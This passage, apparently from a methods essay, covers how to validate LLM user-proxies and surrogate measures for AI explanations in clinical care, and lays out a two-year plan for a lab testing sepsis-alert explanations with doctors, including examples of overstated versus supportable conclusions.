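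Kenny and colleagues then had 14 language models take part in adapted versions of five earlier human studies. Every model's overall correlation with the human rankings was positive. But three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random ranking of three correlates positively half the time. They also treated the human rankings as certain, although the three groups in one study had close scores of 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) adds that a language model can rank conditions correctly while nearly all its decisions are at the floor or ceiling, so a correct ranking is weak evidence of the size of an effect.

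None of this work compares a proxy with live decisions. Validating a proxy requires several deployment studies that isolate the explanation, and the searches described earlier found none. Even a dozen might be too few. *Correlation Between Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction, Mortality, and Quality of Life* used 12 heart trials with 11,549 patients to estimate how well heart attacks around the time of a procedure predict deaths. This surrogate explained 72% of the variation between trials, but the confidence interval ran from 25% to 84%.

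Noise can also make a useless proxy look good. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect on either late-stage cancer or deaths. In a simple regression, late-stage cancer was still a significant predictor of deaths in 94% of the sets. A group that by chance has more late cancers also has more deaths, so the two estimates move together. A lab that measures the proxy and the decisions on the same doctors runs the same risk, because a group that happens to include more able doctors scores well on both. Using different people for the two measurements removes that source of false agreement.

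The opposite mistake is to reject a proxy after one disappointing study. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports simulations in which trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. A valid surrogate will often appear to fail under those conditions.

Medicine also sometimes uses surrogate end points before they are validated. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates to approve cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019, about a third of them the first use of that surrogate in that cancer. Explanation researchers can reasonably use unvalidated proxies too, as long as they say so. A realistic next step is to validate these proxies against offline experiments with professionals. Whether results on past cases hold for live ones can be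 studied later.

### Cheap tests first

Even an unvalidated test may help a lab decide which explanations to test with professionals. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) recommend starting with cheap, general measures, then using simulated users, then people on a simplified task, and finally real users on the real task. Each stage narrows the set of methods. If a comparison needs 32 doctors per arm, testing eight explanations against the prediction alone takes 288 doctors, while testing two takes 96.

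One objection is that an invalid early test may discard the one method that works. Chen and Talwalkar's own study of how to help people match academic papers with suitable reviewers shows how this could happen. With highlights from popular explanation methods, most participants felt helped but made significantly worse decisions. The highlights that did help marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's work, and a faithfulness test would have rejected them because they didn't explain the model at all.

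A lab can limit the damage by using early tests to remove explanations that clearly fail, rather than to choose the best one. It can drop an explanation that doesn't fit on the screen, or one that helps a simulated user no more than a placebo does. It shouldn't drop an explanation just because it came third by two points.

The lab should also test one rejected method with the professionals. If that method does as well as the ones that passed, the lab has reason to distrust the screening. This is more a way to check the screening than to recover a useful method, because if only one of six rejected versions is useful, a random pick has a one-in-six chance of finding it. But if many labs pick at random and publish the results, they will learn how often screening goes wrong.

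### A two-year plan for a small lab

The plan below is for a lab that can recruit doctors and obtain past records with the names removed, but has no hospital willing to change its software. It tests explanations for a sepsis model, and its case numbers depend on these assumptions:

- The model errs in 20% of real cases, and the lab raises this to 25% in the experiment.
- Where the model errs, doctors are right 40% of the time with the prediction alone and 27.5% with an explanation.
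- The intra-class correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.05.
- The lab wants 80% power at the usual 5% threshold.
- A case takes three minutes, and doctors receive $150 an hour.

| Months | Work | Size | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Interviews, ethics application, case preparation | 12 doctors; 80 past cases judged by three experts | Doctors have no real choice to make, or already see the reasons in the record |
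| 5–7 | Screening | 8 versions of the explanation, no participants | No version helps a simulated user more than a placebo does |
| 8–9 | Pilot with the prediction alone | 12 doctors, 480 decisions | Doctors are right on fewer than 20% of the model's errors |
| 10–17 | Main experiment | 128 doctors, 5,120 decisions | No early stop |
| 15–18 | Lay version | 20 people in a pilot, then 200 people and 4,000 decisions | Laypeople in the pilot are right on fewer than 20% of the model's errors |
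| 18–24 | Analysis and protocol for a live trial | Two arms, at least 2,200 alerts | The results give no hospital a reason to run it |

Six months is a reasonable allowance for the interviews, because the intensive-care study described earlier took about that long to complete 14. The interviews should establish when the alert arrives, what the doctor can still change at that point, and which reasons would be new to the doctor.

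The main experiment has four arms: the prediction alone, a placebo explanation, the version that did best in screening, and a rejected version chosen at random. Each doctor works in one arm and decides 40 of the 80 cases, including ten that the model gets wrong. The main comparison, between the best version and the prediction alone, needs about 220 decisions per arm on the model's errors, by the earlier formula. Because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, we multiply that number by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which gives 320 decisions, or 32 doctors per arm. Paying 128 doctors for two hours each costs $38,400. The placebo comparison is secondary because detecting a difference between 37.5% and 27.5% would take about 50 doctors per arm.

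The pilot can show whether the main experiment is likely to be uninformative. If doctors who see only the prediction accept nearly every wrong one, an explanation can't make them accept many more, and the lab needs errors that a doctor could detect from the record. The pilot also shows how quickly the lab can recruit doctors. If finding 12 takes a month, the lab will have only 96 after eight months, enough for three arms. In that case, the lab should show the rejected version to laypeople only, before the main experiment begins. After it begins, the lab shouldn't look at the results until the last doctor has finished, because checking repeatedly makes a false finding more likely.

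Several doctors in each arm decide the same cases, so the lab can also measure whether explanations make doctors agree with each other more, as Jesus and colleagues did with fraud analysts.

The lay version keeps the four arms and the screen but gives each person 20 cases and a one-page guide to normal readings. At $8 each, 200 people cost $1,600. This version is meant to measure how far laypeople's response to explanations differs from doctors'. With these numbers, the lab could reliably detect a difference of about 18 points, for example if an explanation made doctors 12 points less accurate on cases the model gets wrong and laypeople 6 points more accurate. Even with an unlimited number of laypeople, the smallest detectable difference would be about 12.5 points, because the doctors' results are also uncertain.

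A hospital that wants to finish the work can use the protocol to compare the prediction with and without the explanation on live alerts, randomised by case. A hospital with ten eligible alerts a day would need about seven months to collect the 2,200 alerts needed to study overreliance, and three and a half years to collect the 13,000 needed to detect a net gain of two points. If the offline experiment finds harm, the lab should offer the protocol to hospitals that already show such explanations, where the trial would test removing them. The lab posts the protocol publicly, and a hospital that adopts it registers the trial before the first alert.

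The checklist by Manyara and colleagues applies here with little change. The lab should state in both protocols which outcome is a surrogate, which target outcome it stands for, what evidence supports the substitution and whether the study could detect harm. For the offline experiment, the entry would read: "Accuracy on past cases stands in for correct decisions on the ward. No study has validated this substitution for explanations of sepsis alerts."

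### Wording the conclusion

Results that aren't statistically significant cause the most trouble, because people easily misread "no significant difference" as "no difference". *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoids this by setting in advance a 10-point drop in accuracy as the smallest that would matter. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, and the confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 higher. The study calls that comparison inconclusive, and reports no meaningful difference only where the data rule out a drop of 10 points.

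The two-year plan could easily end in the same position. Its estimate of overall accuracy, weighted to the model's real error rate, would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way, so an estimate matching the expected gain of 2 points would be consistent with anything from a small loss to a sizeable gain. The results below are invented.

| Result | Overstated | Supportable |
|---|---|---|
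| Laypeople predict the model's output in 74% of cases with an explanation and 62% without | "The explanation helps users understand the model and catch its mistakes." | "The explanation helped laypeople predict this model's output. We did not test whether they noticed its mistakes." |
| 40 doctors rate version B at 4.2 out of 5 and version A at 3.6 | "Version B provides better decision support." | "These doctors preferred version B. We did not measure their decisions." |
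| On past cases, overall accuracy rises by 2.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 5.7) | "Explanations make no difference to doctors' accuracy." | "The effect on accuracy is uncertain. The data are compatible with a loss of nearly 2 points or a gain of nearly 6." |
| On the model's errors, accuracy falls by 12.5 points (95% interval 3.8 to 21.2) | "Explanations endanger patients." | "On past cases, this explanation led doctors to accept more of the model's mistakes. The effect on live decisions is unknown." |
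| Correct decisions rise 3 points more in wards that got explanations first | "Explanations improved decisions by 3 points." | "Decisions improved more in the wards with explanations. We attribute this to the explanations only if the wards would otherwise have changed alike." |
| In a live trial, doctors follow the model in 85% of cases with an explanation and 80% without | "Explanations improve care by building appropriate trust." | "The explanation led doctors in this hospital to follow the model more often. We do not yet know whether they were right to." |
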